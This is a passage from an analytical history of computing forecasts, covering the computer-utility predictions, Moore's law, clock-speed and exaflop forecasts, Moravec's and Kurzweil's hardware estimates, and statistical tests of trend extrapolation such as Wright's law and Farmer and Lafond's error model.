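Turing had already suggested in his ACE report that people could use the machine remotely over a telephone link, as *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* points out. In the 1950s the operators of SAGE, the American air-defence network, shared computers through their own screens. Time-sharing provided a general way to share a computer, which switches among its users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated an early time-sharing system in 1961.

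That year John McCarthy, a computer scientist then at MIT, suggested in a lecture that companies might one day sell computing as a public utility, like the telephone system. Subscribers would pay only for the capacity they used but would have access to the programs of a very large machine. Some could sell their own services to other subscribers. McCarthy described this as a possibility and gave no date.

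Martin Greenberger of MIT wrote in *The Computers of Tomorrow* (*The Atlantic*, 1964) that an interactive computer service from a commercial "information utility" might be as common by 2000 as telephone service was in 1964. His examples included shopping from a catalogue on a home terminal, libraries linked to homes and offices, and medical records for hospitals.

The Canadian engineer Douglas Parkhill wrote the fullest account, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966). He compared computing with electricity and considered public, private and government ownership. He also described customers who could draw more or less computing as they needed it from a supply that seemed unlimited, and cloud companies now advertise their services in nearly the same terms.

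Other forecasters gave much earlier dates than Greenberger. *History of Computer Communications* quotes Manley Irwin of the Federal Communications Commission, who wrote in 1966 that data centres were expected to sell computing to the general public within ten years, somewhat as power companies sold electricity. General Electric projected that three-quarters of all computers would support time-sharing by 1970. *Business Week* expected the time-sharing market to grow 125-fold in five years, from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion, or about 2.6x a year.

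None of these forecasts came true on time. Most computers in 1970 still ran jobs in batches, one after another. Time-sharing did become a multibillion-dollar business, but only in the late 1970s, and its customers were mostly companies and universities. Software contributed to the delay. MIT and its partners began Multics, a system meant to run a computer utility, in the mid-1960s, but it did not open to MIT's users until 1969. By then a laboratory could buy a minicomputer, about the size of a wardrobe, for a small fraction of the price of a mainframe.

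### Two general forecasts of the 1960s

The most systematic forecast of the period came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published it in 1964 as *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. This is meant to keep the most senior or talkative person from dominating. Eighty-two people took part over several rounds, and Gordon and Helmer reported the median predicted date for each development.

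The experts expected automatic language translation in about 1972, a central data store with wide public or specialist access in about 1980, and a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test in about 1990. The data store came slightly earlier than they expected, as the online services Dialog and Lexis were selling searches of large central databases by 1973. The other two took decades longer than forecast. Translation programs of the 1970s produced rough drafts at best, and no machine of 1990 could understand the questions in a general intelligence test. The data store needed only more storage and better telephone connections, while translation and the IQ test needed advances in software that nobody knew how to make.

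In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included both time-shared computers that homes and businesses would pay for by use and home computers that would help run a household and communicate with the outside world. People had both by 2000. Richard Albright graded the whole list in 2002 and found the computing and communications items the most accurate.

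Kahn and Wiener also extrapolated a trend. Their measure of a computer's power was the size of its memory divided by the time it took to add two numbers. They wrote that this had risen tenfold every two or three years for fifteen years. If it continued for another 33 years, the total increase would be

10^(33 ÷ 3) = 10¹¹ at the slower rate, and 10^(33 ÷ 2) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ at the faster one.

They gave the range as 10¹¹ to 10¹⁶. This was a scenario, since they did not claim that the trend would last, but we can check it roughly against the fastest machines of the two periods. The Control Data 6600 had about 1 megabyte of memory and did up to 3 million operations a second. ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer at the end of 2000, had 6 million times as much memory and 4 million times the peak speed. Multiplying the two increases gives about 2.5 × 10¹³, in the middle of the range.

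That success depends on counting all 8,192 of ASCI White's processors, which worked at once. Each took about 3 nanoseconds per addition, compared with 400 for the 6600. If only one processor is counted, the increase is about 10⁹, a hundredth of the bottom of the range. The trend continued only because engineers switched from making one processor faster to connecting thousands. The range was also wide, at five orders of magnitude, and the measure multiplies memory by speed, so it rises about twice as many orders of magnitude as either alone.

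### The personal computer

Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. Microprocessors undermined Grosch's law because they were mass-produced. Designing a processor is expensive, but a factory can make millions of copies, so each buyer pays only a tiny share of the design cost. Mainframe makers had to recover their design costs from a few hundred or a few thousand customers. As chips improved in line with Moore's law, the cheapest computing came from small machines that sold in huge numbers.

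*Grosch's law re-revisited*, a 1985 paper published in *Communications of the ACM* partway through the change, found that the law seemed to hold within each class of computer, such as mainframes or microcomputers, but not between classes. A bigger mainframe could still be better value than a smaller one, while a desktop machine was better value than both. The utility forecast depended on the comparison between classes. By the early 1990s, according to the Shape of Code, microprocessors' advantage in cost and performance had wiped out the older kinds of machine.

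In the 1980s, forecasters turned to personal computers. They had a new price trend to extend, and a computer on the desk needed no telephone line and did not slow down when other people logged in. According to Fourmilab, the website of the software entrepreneur John Walker, the industry widely believed that every home would have a computer for writing, shopping and banking. Sales to homes stalled after an initial burst. The US Census Bureau found a computer in 8% of households in 1984 and 51% in 2000, so the prediction was sound, but home computers spread much too slowly for the companies that had bet on it.

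In 1991, when personal computers were already common, the futurist Paul Saffo declared the personal computer dead in *The New York Times* (the article is in Elon University's collection of predictions). He expected networked information appliances to replace it. His declaration was premature, since annual sales of personal computers exceeded 100 million by 2000, but the smartphone later fitted his description of the replacement well.

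### Was the utility forecast right?

Computing moved back towards central facilities once fast internet connections became common. Amazon began renting out servers by the hour in 2006, and customers paid for what they used, as McCarthy had suggested. The journalist Battelle (2011) argued in *Maybe There Really Will Only Be Five Computers…* that the growth of cloud computing might make the supposed Watson quotation true in a way. Many companies now pay for AI in a similar way, by the amount of text processed by a model running in a distant data centre.

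Greenberger's forecast is the fairest to score because it has a date and a standard of comparison. About four in five American homes had a telephone in 1964. If home internet access counts as an interactive computer service, only about two in five had it in August 2000, and the share reached four in five around 2016. By that measure, Greenberger's 36-year forecast was about 16 years early. Irwin, who expected a utility for the general public by 1976, was at least 20 years early.

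The utility's advocates were less accurate about what users would have at home. They mostly imagined a terminal with little computing power of its own. Instead, people reach the cloud through phones and laptops, which are powerful computers and still do much of the world's computing.

Their economic argument proved the least accurate. A modern data centre contains many copies of the same mass-produced chips, so its computing power rises roughly in proportion to its cost. Colossus 2 cost about $35.8 billion, or 1.2 million times the roughly $30,000 price of a single H100 in 2023. Under Grosch's law it would be more than a trillion times as fast as that chip, but its actual capacity is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s.

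Large facilities still have other economies of scale. The Shape of Code lists bulk discounts and fixed costs shared among many systems. Cloud companies also keep machines busy by renting them to customers who need them at different times, which was one of the original arguments for time-sharing. The largest AI sites also exist because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, which is easiest when they are close together.

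The forecast was right about remote, metered access but too early. Its main economic argument for central machines stopped being true about 15 years before cloud computing began. Computing also did not return to a small number of machines. Battelle's version of the forecast is correct only if a company's whole network counts as one computer.

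## Moore's law and forecasts of hardware speed, 1965 to 2022

The microprocessors that ended the economic case for one big shared computer came out of a trend that Gordon Moore had extrapolated in 1965. Moore was then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker, and he co-founded Intel three years later. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) expected the new chips to lead to "home computers—or at least terminals connected to a central computer", without taking sides on central machines.

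### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's argument was about the cost of each component on a chip. A piece of silicon costs about the same to process whether it holds ten components or twenty, so adding more makes each one cheaper. But each added component also increases the chance of a defect, and beyond some number the factory throws away so many faulty chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much.

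He had five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. They lay close to a line that started at a single transistor in 1959 and doubled every year. Extended to 1975, the line gives

2^(1975 − 1959) = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 components,

which Moore rounded to 65,000. He also checked that such a chip was physically possible. Existing techniques could already fit 250,000 components into a square inch, so 65,000 would need only a quarter of that.

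The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the following decade instead of the ten Moore forecast. By that count, his forecast was too high by a factor of two over a period in which the number of components rose about 500-fold.

The forecast's accuracy depends on which chips are counted, though. Moore's 1975 data point was a 16,384-bit memory made from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which store data as packets of charge. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, writes that CCD memories failed because natural background radiation disrupted them. Ordinary memory chips (DRAM) of the same capacity went on sale in 1976. They used a transistor and a capacitor for each bit, or at least 33,000 components in all, a quarter of what yearly doubling implies for that year. Mollick also points out that Moore's later graph has no points for 1965 to 1968, because no product of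 those years came near the possible maximum. Moore was tracking the most components that factories could put on a chip, and typical chips had far fewer.

By 1975 he no longer expected yearly doubling to last. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into three parts:

20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × about 100 (better use of the space) ≈ 64,000

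CCD memories wasted so little space that Moore thought cleverer layouts could increase the number of components on a chip by at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines had together contributed a factor of 640 in 16 years, a doubling every 21 months. Moore therefore predicted that growth would slow to about a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. He was right about the new rate, but the slowdown came almost immediately once CCD memories failed, and chips of the late 1970s had fewer components than he had forecast.

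The two-year doubling rate has held up well. Intel's 4004 microprocessor of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors and the H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, which is 25 doublings in 51 years, or one every two years. But much of the growth came from bigger chips. The H100 has nearly 70 times the area of the 4004, and the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years. Density has grown even more slowly in recent years. *The pace of progress 4 years later* estimates that the densest chips made with the 3-nanometre process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC introduced in 2023 were about 35% denser than the previous leader, Apple's M1 of 2020. Doubling every two years would have brought a gain of 180% over those three years.

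People also quote a version of Moore's law with a doubling every 18 months, but Mollick found nobody who could trace it to a source. Using data on 43 memory chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, he found that density doubled every 26 months. Over 20 years, density would grow about 10,000-fold at the 18-month rate and 600-fold at the 26-month rate, so anyone testing "Moore's law" has to say which version they mean. Mollick's main criticism is that the law looks like one accurate forecast only because people kept replacing the forecast with a new one.

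### How the forecast became a schedule

Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody planned their business around the 1975 forecast. Self-fulfilment therefore can't explain much of the law's accuracy in its first ten years.

Competition changed this around 1980. When developing 64-kilobit memory chips, American companies tried ambitious new techniques and ran late. In earlier years the whole generation of chips would have been delayed, but Japanese companies, which had upgraded their existing designs, reached the market almost two years ahead of most American firms and took it over. Trying to get ahead of the industry was no safer than falling behind, because a company that delayed its current chip to work on more advanced techniques lost sales to rivals that had already cut their costs through mass production. Mollick argues that this pressure kept the whole industry at one pace.

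From 1992, American chip makers wrote the pace of Moore's law into a 15-year roadmap, which became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) when companies from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined. A new generation of chips needs printing machines, wafers, chemicals and design software from many separate firms, and none of them gains by being ready years before the rest. The roadmap solved this problem by giving them shared dates. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001) described its task as finding out what the industry needed to "continue to stay on Moore's Law". Its tables marked in red any target that nobody yet knew how to manufacture, so that companies would direct research there. Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) likewise calls the trend a guiding principle for the industry.

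Moore's law is a poor guide to how well extrapolation works elsewhere, because thousands of engineers had the forecast as their target and their employers spent more and more to meet it. But a shared target was not enough by itself, since the industry missed the clock speed target set in the same roadmap.

### The end of rising clock speeds

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. From the late 1980s to 2002 clock speeds doubled nearly every 18 months, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014). Smaller transistors switch faster, and for decades they did so without making chips hotter. Moore had noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit allows higher speed for the same power per unit area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is

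power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Suppose that a new generation makes every dimension 1.4 times smaller, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance falls 1.4-fold, and frequency can rise 1.4-fold. The heat then depends on the voltage:

- If voltage also falls 1.4-fold, each transistor uses half as much power, and the heat per square millimetre stays the same.
- If voltage cannot fall, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat per square millimetre doubles.

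Chip voltages stopped falling much in the early 2000s, at around one volt. Transistors that work at lower voltages leak more current when they are off, and by then leakage already accounted for a large part of a chip's power use. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in late 2004, and the company cancelled a 4 GHz version. Chip makers used their extra transistors to add processor cores instead.

The 2001 roadmap predicted that clock speeds would keep rising. The table compares its forecasts with the fastest commercial processor launched by each date. From 2007 the fastest processors were IBM's server and mainframe chips.

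| Year | ITRS forecast in 2001 (GHz) | Fastest launched by then (GHz) | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The roadmap was already more cautious than a plain extrapolation. Its forecasts rise by 21% a year on average, whereas doubling every 18 months means a rise of about 59% a year. In April 2002, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, said that chips would reach 30 GHz by 2010, which was almost six times the speed of the fastest processor in 2010. He also expected chips to have 10 billion transistors by then, about four times as many as Intel's largest chip of 2010 had.

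An older edition of the roadmap, from 1999, was more accurate. It forecast clock speeds of 3.5 GHz for 2004 and 4.15 GHz for 2005 (Design & Reuse, 2001), both within about 10% of the actual speeds. The 2001 edition raised the 2005 forecast to 5.2 GHz, shortly before the trend of rising clock speeds ended.

The error in the 2001 edition came largely from its forecast that voltage would fall from 1.1 volts to 0.4 by 2016. On that basis, a 28.8 GHz processor could run on 288 watts. At 1.1 volts it would need (1.1 ÷ 0.4)² = 7.6 times as much power, or nearly 2,200 watts excluding leakage, which is more heat than any desktop computer could remove from one chip.

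In 2000 Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues predicted in *Clock Rate versus IPC* that gains in clock speed would diminish, partly because the wires on a chip do not speed up as they shrink. The roadmap's early-2000s editions gave several reasons why clock speeds could not keep doubling with each generation, but *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* found that they included power dissipation, or heat, only from 2007. The roadmap's successor, IRDS (2016), treated constant power density as a fixed limit on high-performance chips. According to Overclock3D's *Intel discusses the difficulties of increasing CPU frequencies*, desktop enthusiasts who raised the voltage and fitted better cooling got about 5 GHz from Intel's 2017 chips, the same as from its 2011 chips.

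Computers still kept getting faster. LineShine, the Chinese machine that led the ranking in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), has processors that run at 1.55 GHz, slower than the roadmap's figure for 2001, but it is fast because it has 13.8 million cores.

### Supercomputers and the exaflop

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. Because it has used the same test for so long, the list is good for checking extrapolations. Around 2010, the big question was when a machine would reach an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

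insideHPC's *Exascale by 2018* (2012) estimated the date from the previous two thousandfold steps. Going from a gigaflop to a teraflop had taken 11 years, at 87.5% growth a year. Going on to a petaflop, which IBM's Roadrunner reached in 2008, had taken 12 years, at 78%. Another thousandfold at those rates would take until 2019 or 2020. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's editors, made a similar extrapolation and estimated about 2020, as CIO (2012) reported.

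Official targets were earlier. A 2008 study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, considered what it would take to build an exaflop machine by 2015 that used no more than 20 MW, and concluded that the technology then in development would not be enough. The US Department of Energy later aimed for 2018.

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed an exaflop in May 2022. The wait was 14 years, about two years longer than Dongarra's extrapolation implied. In June 2020 the fastest machine was Japan's Fugaku, with 0.42 exaflops, so his estimate was too high by a factor of 2.4. The 2018 target missed by more, as the fastest machine in June of that year reached 122 petaflops, about an eighth of an exaflop (TOP500, 2018).

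Growth had already slowed when people made these forecasts, though few had noticed. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, dated the break to 2008 and separated its causes. They used new systems without special accelerator chips to measure the speed of each processor and the number of processors in each machine:

| | Before 2008 | After 2008 |
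|---|---|---|
| Speed per processor | 1.45x a year | 1.45x a year |
| Processors per machine | 1.29x a year | 1.07x a year |
| Performance of the listed systems | 1.91x a year | 1.55x a year (500th system) |

Processors kept improving at the same rate, thanks to more cores on each chip, but buyers began adding processors more slowly. Performance growth therefore fell from about 1,000-fold in 11 years to about 100-fold over the same length of time. Someone extrapolating from total performance alone would have missed that part of the growth had come from increasingly large machines, which cost more and need more power.

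A second slowdown, in the average performance of the systems on the list, began in 2013. The combined performance of the 500 systems was 1.56 exaflops in June 2019 (The Next Platform, 2019) and 19.57 exaflops in November 2026 (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). The total therefore grew 1.41x a year, and at that rate a thousandfold rise takes 20 years. In the last six months of the period, it rose only 4.4%.

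Power became the tightest constraint on the largest machines. Shortly before Frontier, the IEEE Computer Society calculated that reaching an exaflop would take ten times the energy efficiency of Summit, the leading machine of 2019. But Frontier did it with only about 3.5 times Summit's efficiency and drew 21 MW, close to the old 20 MW goal. LineShine, four years later, is twice as fast as Frontier was at its debut, but it also draws twice the power, 42.2 MW. Its designers had no access to American accelerator chips, so the comparison slightly understates the state of the art.

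The TOP500 list has also stopped covering much of the growth in computing. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that only 27 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest in the list's history. The organisers think new hardware is going instead into AI data centres, whose owners mostly don't submit them for ranking. Extending the TOP500 trend to predict the size of the world's largest computers would now give a figure that is far too low.

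### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil are best known for predicting machines as intelligent as people. Both started from a hardware forecast, which we can score separately from the prediction about intelligence. They estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then extended the trend in computing power per dollar to predict when a cheap computer would match that number.

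Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) estimated the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations a second. In 1998 Moravec raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. Kurzweil's estimates were 2 × 10¹⁶ in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The outcomes below are peak speeds at launch prices, not adjusted for inflation. All but the first are for 32-bit operations on graphics chips.

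| Forecast | Operations per second | Price | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million | Before 2010 | Reached in 2003 (Virginia Tech's System X, about $5 million) |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 | 2030 | Reached by 2020 (PlayStation 5, $499) |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | "Cheap machines" | 2020s | Reached in 2025 (Nvidia RTX 5090, about $2,000 for the card) |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹² | $1,000 | 2009 | Reached in 2008 (AMD Radeon HD 4870, $299 for the card) |
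| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 | About 1.3 × 10¹³, or 1,500 times too high |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | About 2020 | About 3 × 10¹³, or over 300 times too high |

Moravec's forecasts did well and Kurzweil's longer ones did badly, mostly because they assumed different growth rates. Moravec's two forecasts of 1988 imply that the price of a given speed would fall 10,000-fold in 20 years, or that performance per dollar would double every 18 months. Kurzweil thought that the growth rate itself was rising, and his forecasts for 2009 and 2019 imply a 20,000-fold gain in ten years, or a doubling every 8.4 months. Hardware improved far more slowly than that. Counting 8-bit operations, which suit much AI work, reduces the error in his 2019 forecast, but the forecast is still about 100 times too high.

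Moravec's forecast scores well only if graphics chips are counted. He measured power in ordinary processor instructions. A 16-core desktop processor that runs at 5 GHz and completes four instructions per core in each cycle does about 3 × 10¹¹ instructions a second, roughly 1/300 of his 1998 figure. Counting graphics chips is fair for AI, which mostly consists of arithmetic they do well, but they are no use for many other programs.

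Kurzweil's 2005 book also charts clock speeds from 1976 to 2016. According to the chart's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the values from 2001 onwards came from the 2002 update of the ITRS roadmap, so the last 15 years of the chart were mostly an industry forecast. Clock speeds had already stalled when the book came out.

Hardware speed alone does not test the forecasts of machine intelligence. A PlayStation 5 has the computing power that Moravec once attributed to a brain, but it does not think. Uncertainty about the brain's speed also mattered as much as the hardware trend. Moravec's 1998 estimate and Kurzweil's 1999 estimate differ by a factor of 200, equivalent to more than 11 years of progress at a doubling every 18 months.

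### The price of AI computing

Performance per dollar is still the hardware trend that matters most for AI, because it determines how much compute a given budget buys. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold and divides it by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half the size doesn't count as higher performance.

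By this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%) from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's trends page still gave that rate in November 2026. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over nine years, also 49% a year.

Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Extrapolating from either period alone would have given a badly wrong estimate for the other. At 49% a year, a dollar at the end of 2030 would buy 7.3 times as much performance as at the end of 2025, with a range of 4.7 to 12.6 times across the confidence interval.

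The figures include only the chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) likewise uses purchase prices and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, so the chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

On a fixed budget, chips improving at this rate would let training compute grow only about 1.5x a year, so most of the actual growth has come from companies spending more and training for longer.

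In 2022 Epoch AI also tried to forecast when chips would stop improving. *Predicting GPU Performance* studied 1,948 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that smaller transistors and more cores explained nearly all their progress. It extended both trends, but assumed that transistors could shrink only to about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and that each core would still need some minimum number of transistors. In the median simulation, transistors stopped shrinking in about 2030 and the number of cores stopped growing in about 2033. The paper forecast that progress would end between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

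It is too early to judge the forecast because the earliest of those dates is still ahead, although the RTX 5090 has already reached the bottom of the speed range. The model left out chips built in stacked layers and the specialised circuits (tensor cores) that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The H100's tensor cores performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers in the year Epoch AI made the forecast. Chips for AI could therefore keep getting faster for some time after ordinary 32-bit speed levels off.

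Engineers have also predicted limits too early. In the late 1970s they expected that printing circuits with light would stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some firms developed expensive alternatives. Chip makers still print circuits with light, at much shorter wavelengths. The 2001 roadmap forecast that the flat transistor design of its day would approach its limits within 10 to 15 years. That was about right, but in 2011 Intel adopted a transistor with a raised fin, and chips kept getting denser.

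## What systematic tests of technology forecasts found

The hardware forecasts of Moore, Moravec and Kurzweil are too few and too famous to show how well trend extrapolation works in general. Several research groups have instead tested many forecasts at once. Some applied one forecasting rule to the price records of dozens of technologies and compared its forecasts with later prices. Others graded whole lists of predictions.

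### Moore's law against Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. This relationship is now called Wright's law. Researchers who compare technologies also use "Moore's law" in a general sense, for a cost that falls by a constant percentage each year. In symbols,

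Moore's law: cost = A × e^(−at)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−b)

Here t is time in years, x is the total number of units ever produced, and A, B, a and b are constants that differ between technologies. Under Wright's law, each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b).

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both rules and four others. They collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each covering 10 to 39 years. They fitted every rule to the earlier years of each record and used it to forecast the later ones.

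Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining rules, so accuracy depended much more on the technology than on the rule. Errors also grew as forecasts reached further into the future. Using data up to 2009, the researchers forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

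This test gave Wright's law an advantage, because the law forecasts cost at a given level of production and the researchers supplied the actual level. A real forecaster would have to predict production as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test on 51 technologies. It also assumed that future production was known, and Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's.

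Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two rules could give such similar results. If total production grows exponentially, as x = e^(gt), then Wright's law becomes

cost = B × e^(−bgt),

which is Moore's law with a = b × g. Lafond and colleagues' estimates for transistors fit this well. Total production grew at g = 0.58 (79% a year) and b was 0.85, so the price should have fallen at 0.85 × 0.58 = 0.49. The measured rate was 0.50, or 39% a year.

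If production suddenly sped up or stalled, Wright's law implies that the price would fall faster or more slowly, while Moore's law implies that it would keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which was right. Using Wright's law also requires deciding which production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 analysis of equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that different reasonable choices gave materially different cost projections even at the same learning rate. Someone forecasting the price of AI chips would have to decide whether to count all processors or only those made for AI.

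### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far wrong an extrapolation is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the shocks, a measure of their typical size.

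Suppose that a forecaster has m yearly changes to work from and wants to forecast t years ahead. The error has two sources:

1. **Future shocks.** Each of the next t years brings a new shock with variance K². Independent variances add up, so together they contribute t × K².
2. **A wrong drift.** The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m changes. Past shocks do not cancel out exactly, so the average has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies this mistake by t, which multiplies its variance by t² and contributes t² × K²/m.

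Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two contributions also add:

expected squared error = K² × (t + t²/m)

Future shocks account for most of the forecast error when the forecast horizon, t, is shorter than the historical record, m. Future shocks and error in the estimated drift contribute equally when t equals m, and the drift error is larger at longer horizons.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as expected, probably because shocks are not independent and good or bad years tend to come in a row. The formula matched the data once they assumed that 63% of each year's shock recurred the next year. Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly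 changes, the most they could test properly.

### A worked example

Transistor prices are a suitable computing example. In Farmer and Lafond's data they fell by 39% a year with a volatility of 0.24, so a typical year's price was about 27% above or below what the drift implied. Take a ten-year record, with m = 10. For a forecast two years ahead,

t + t²/m = 2 + 4/10 = 2.4, and the standard error is 0.24 × √2.4 = 0.37.

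A 90% range normally extends 1.64 standard errors either way. Estimating the volatility from only ten changes adds uncertainty, which raises the multiplier to 1.83. The range is therefore 0.68 either way in natural logarithms. Since e^0.68 is about 2, the true price should be within a factor of two of the forecast nine times in ten.

The table repeats the calculation for longer horizons. The last column uses the version with correlated shocks, which is approximate for a record this short.

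| Years ahead | t + t²/m | Central forecast | 90% range, independent shocks | 90% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 times cheaper | 1.4 to 5.4 times | 1.2 to 6.2 times |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12 times cheaper | 3.7 to 41 times | 2.5 to 58 times |
| 10 | 20 | 148 times cheaper | 21 to 1,060 times | 11 to 2,030 times |

With correlated shocks, the ten-year forecast could be wrong by a factor of 14 in either direction. It still excludes many outcomes, since the smallest price fall in that range is 11-fold. But a planner who needed a budget accurate to within a factor of two could not rely on it for more than about two years.

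The result depends heavily on the assumed volatility. Using the volatility of memory chips, 0.38, would widen the ten-year range from a factor of 14 to a factor of about 63. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster generally have higher volatility, so computing prices are harder to forecast to within a given factor than prices of materials such as aluminium. The volatility of AI chips may be closer to that of memory than that of transistors, because their performance per dollar has improved so unevenly.

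The formula also helps to judge whether a forecast missed because of random shocks or a flawed method. For a technology as volatile as transistors, with correlated shocks, a 20-year forecast based on ten years of data has a 90% range of about a factor of 100 in either direction. Ordinary shocks are therefore unlikely to explain Kurzweil's 1,500-fold miss for 2019.

### Why spending on compute may break the model

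Farmer and Lafond tested their model on unit costs, mostly of products that many firms make. Training compute also depends on how much a few companies decide to spend, and those companies watch one another and share investors. A change in sentiment could affect them all at once and alter the drift for years, but the model assumes the drift is constant.

Spending also has a limit. If capital expenditure on AI doubled every year from its 2026 level of about $1 trillion, it would reach $32 trillion in five years, about the size of the American economy. A random walk does not account for this limit, so its forecast range would extend too far upwards.

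Quantities can be much harder to extrapolate than costs. In Farmer and Lafond's paper, a simple extrapolation of solar power's growth suggested that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They gave no tested error range but said they hoped to develop one. Solar power supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a smaller share of its total energy, so the extrapolation will almost certainly prove far too high.

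### Later tests

Later tests have mostly supported extrapolating trends in costs and chips. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues that fitted Moore's law to processors' transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the actual values from 2014 to 2018 fell within the study's prediction intervals. However, four years is a short test for a model fitted to 44 years of data, and if prediction intervals are wide, actual values can fall within them even when the forecast is imprecise.

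In 2021 Meng and colleagues compared Moore's and Wright's laws with experts' forecasts of the cost of six energy technologies. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 paper, the experience-curve models did better than the experts, but all the methods tended to predict smaller cost reductions than occurred. Farmer and Lafond had found a slight bias in the other direction for horizons of more than 11 years, so no simple correction would work for every trend.

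### Do the data favour survivors?

These databases include only technologies with years of published prices, which failed products rarely have. CCD memories, for example, failed too soon to leave a ten-year record. Nagy and colleagues included whatever suitable data they could find, and Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their database comes from published experience curves and is not a representative sample.

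Farmer and Lafond filtered their data further, starting with 66 technologies and dropping 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14% a year. They chose which technologies to drop using each one's full record, including the years on which they then tested their forecasts, so they excluded nuclear power using information that a forecaster in the 1960s could not have had.

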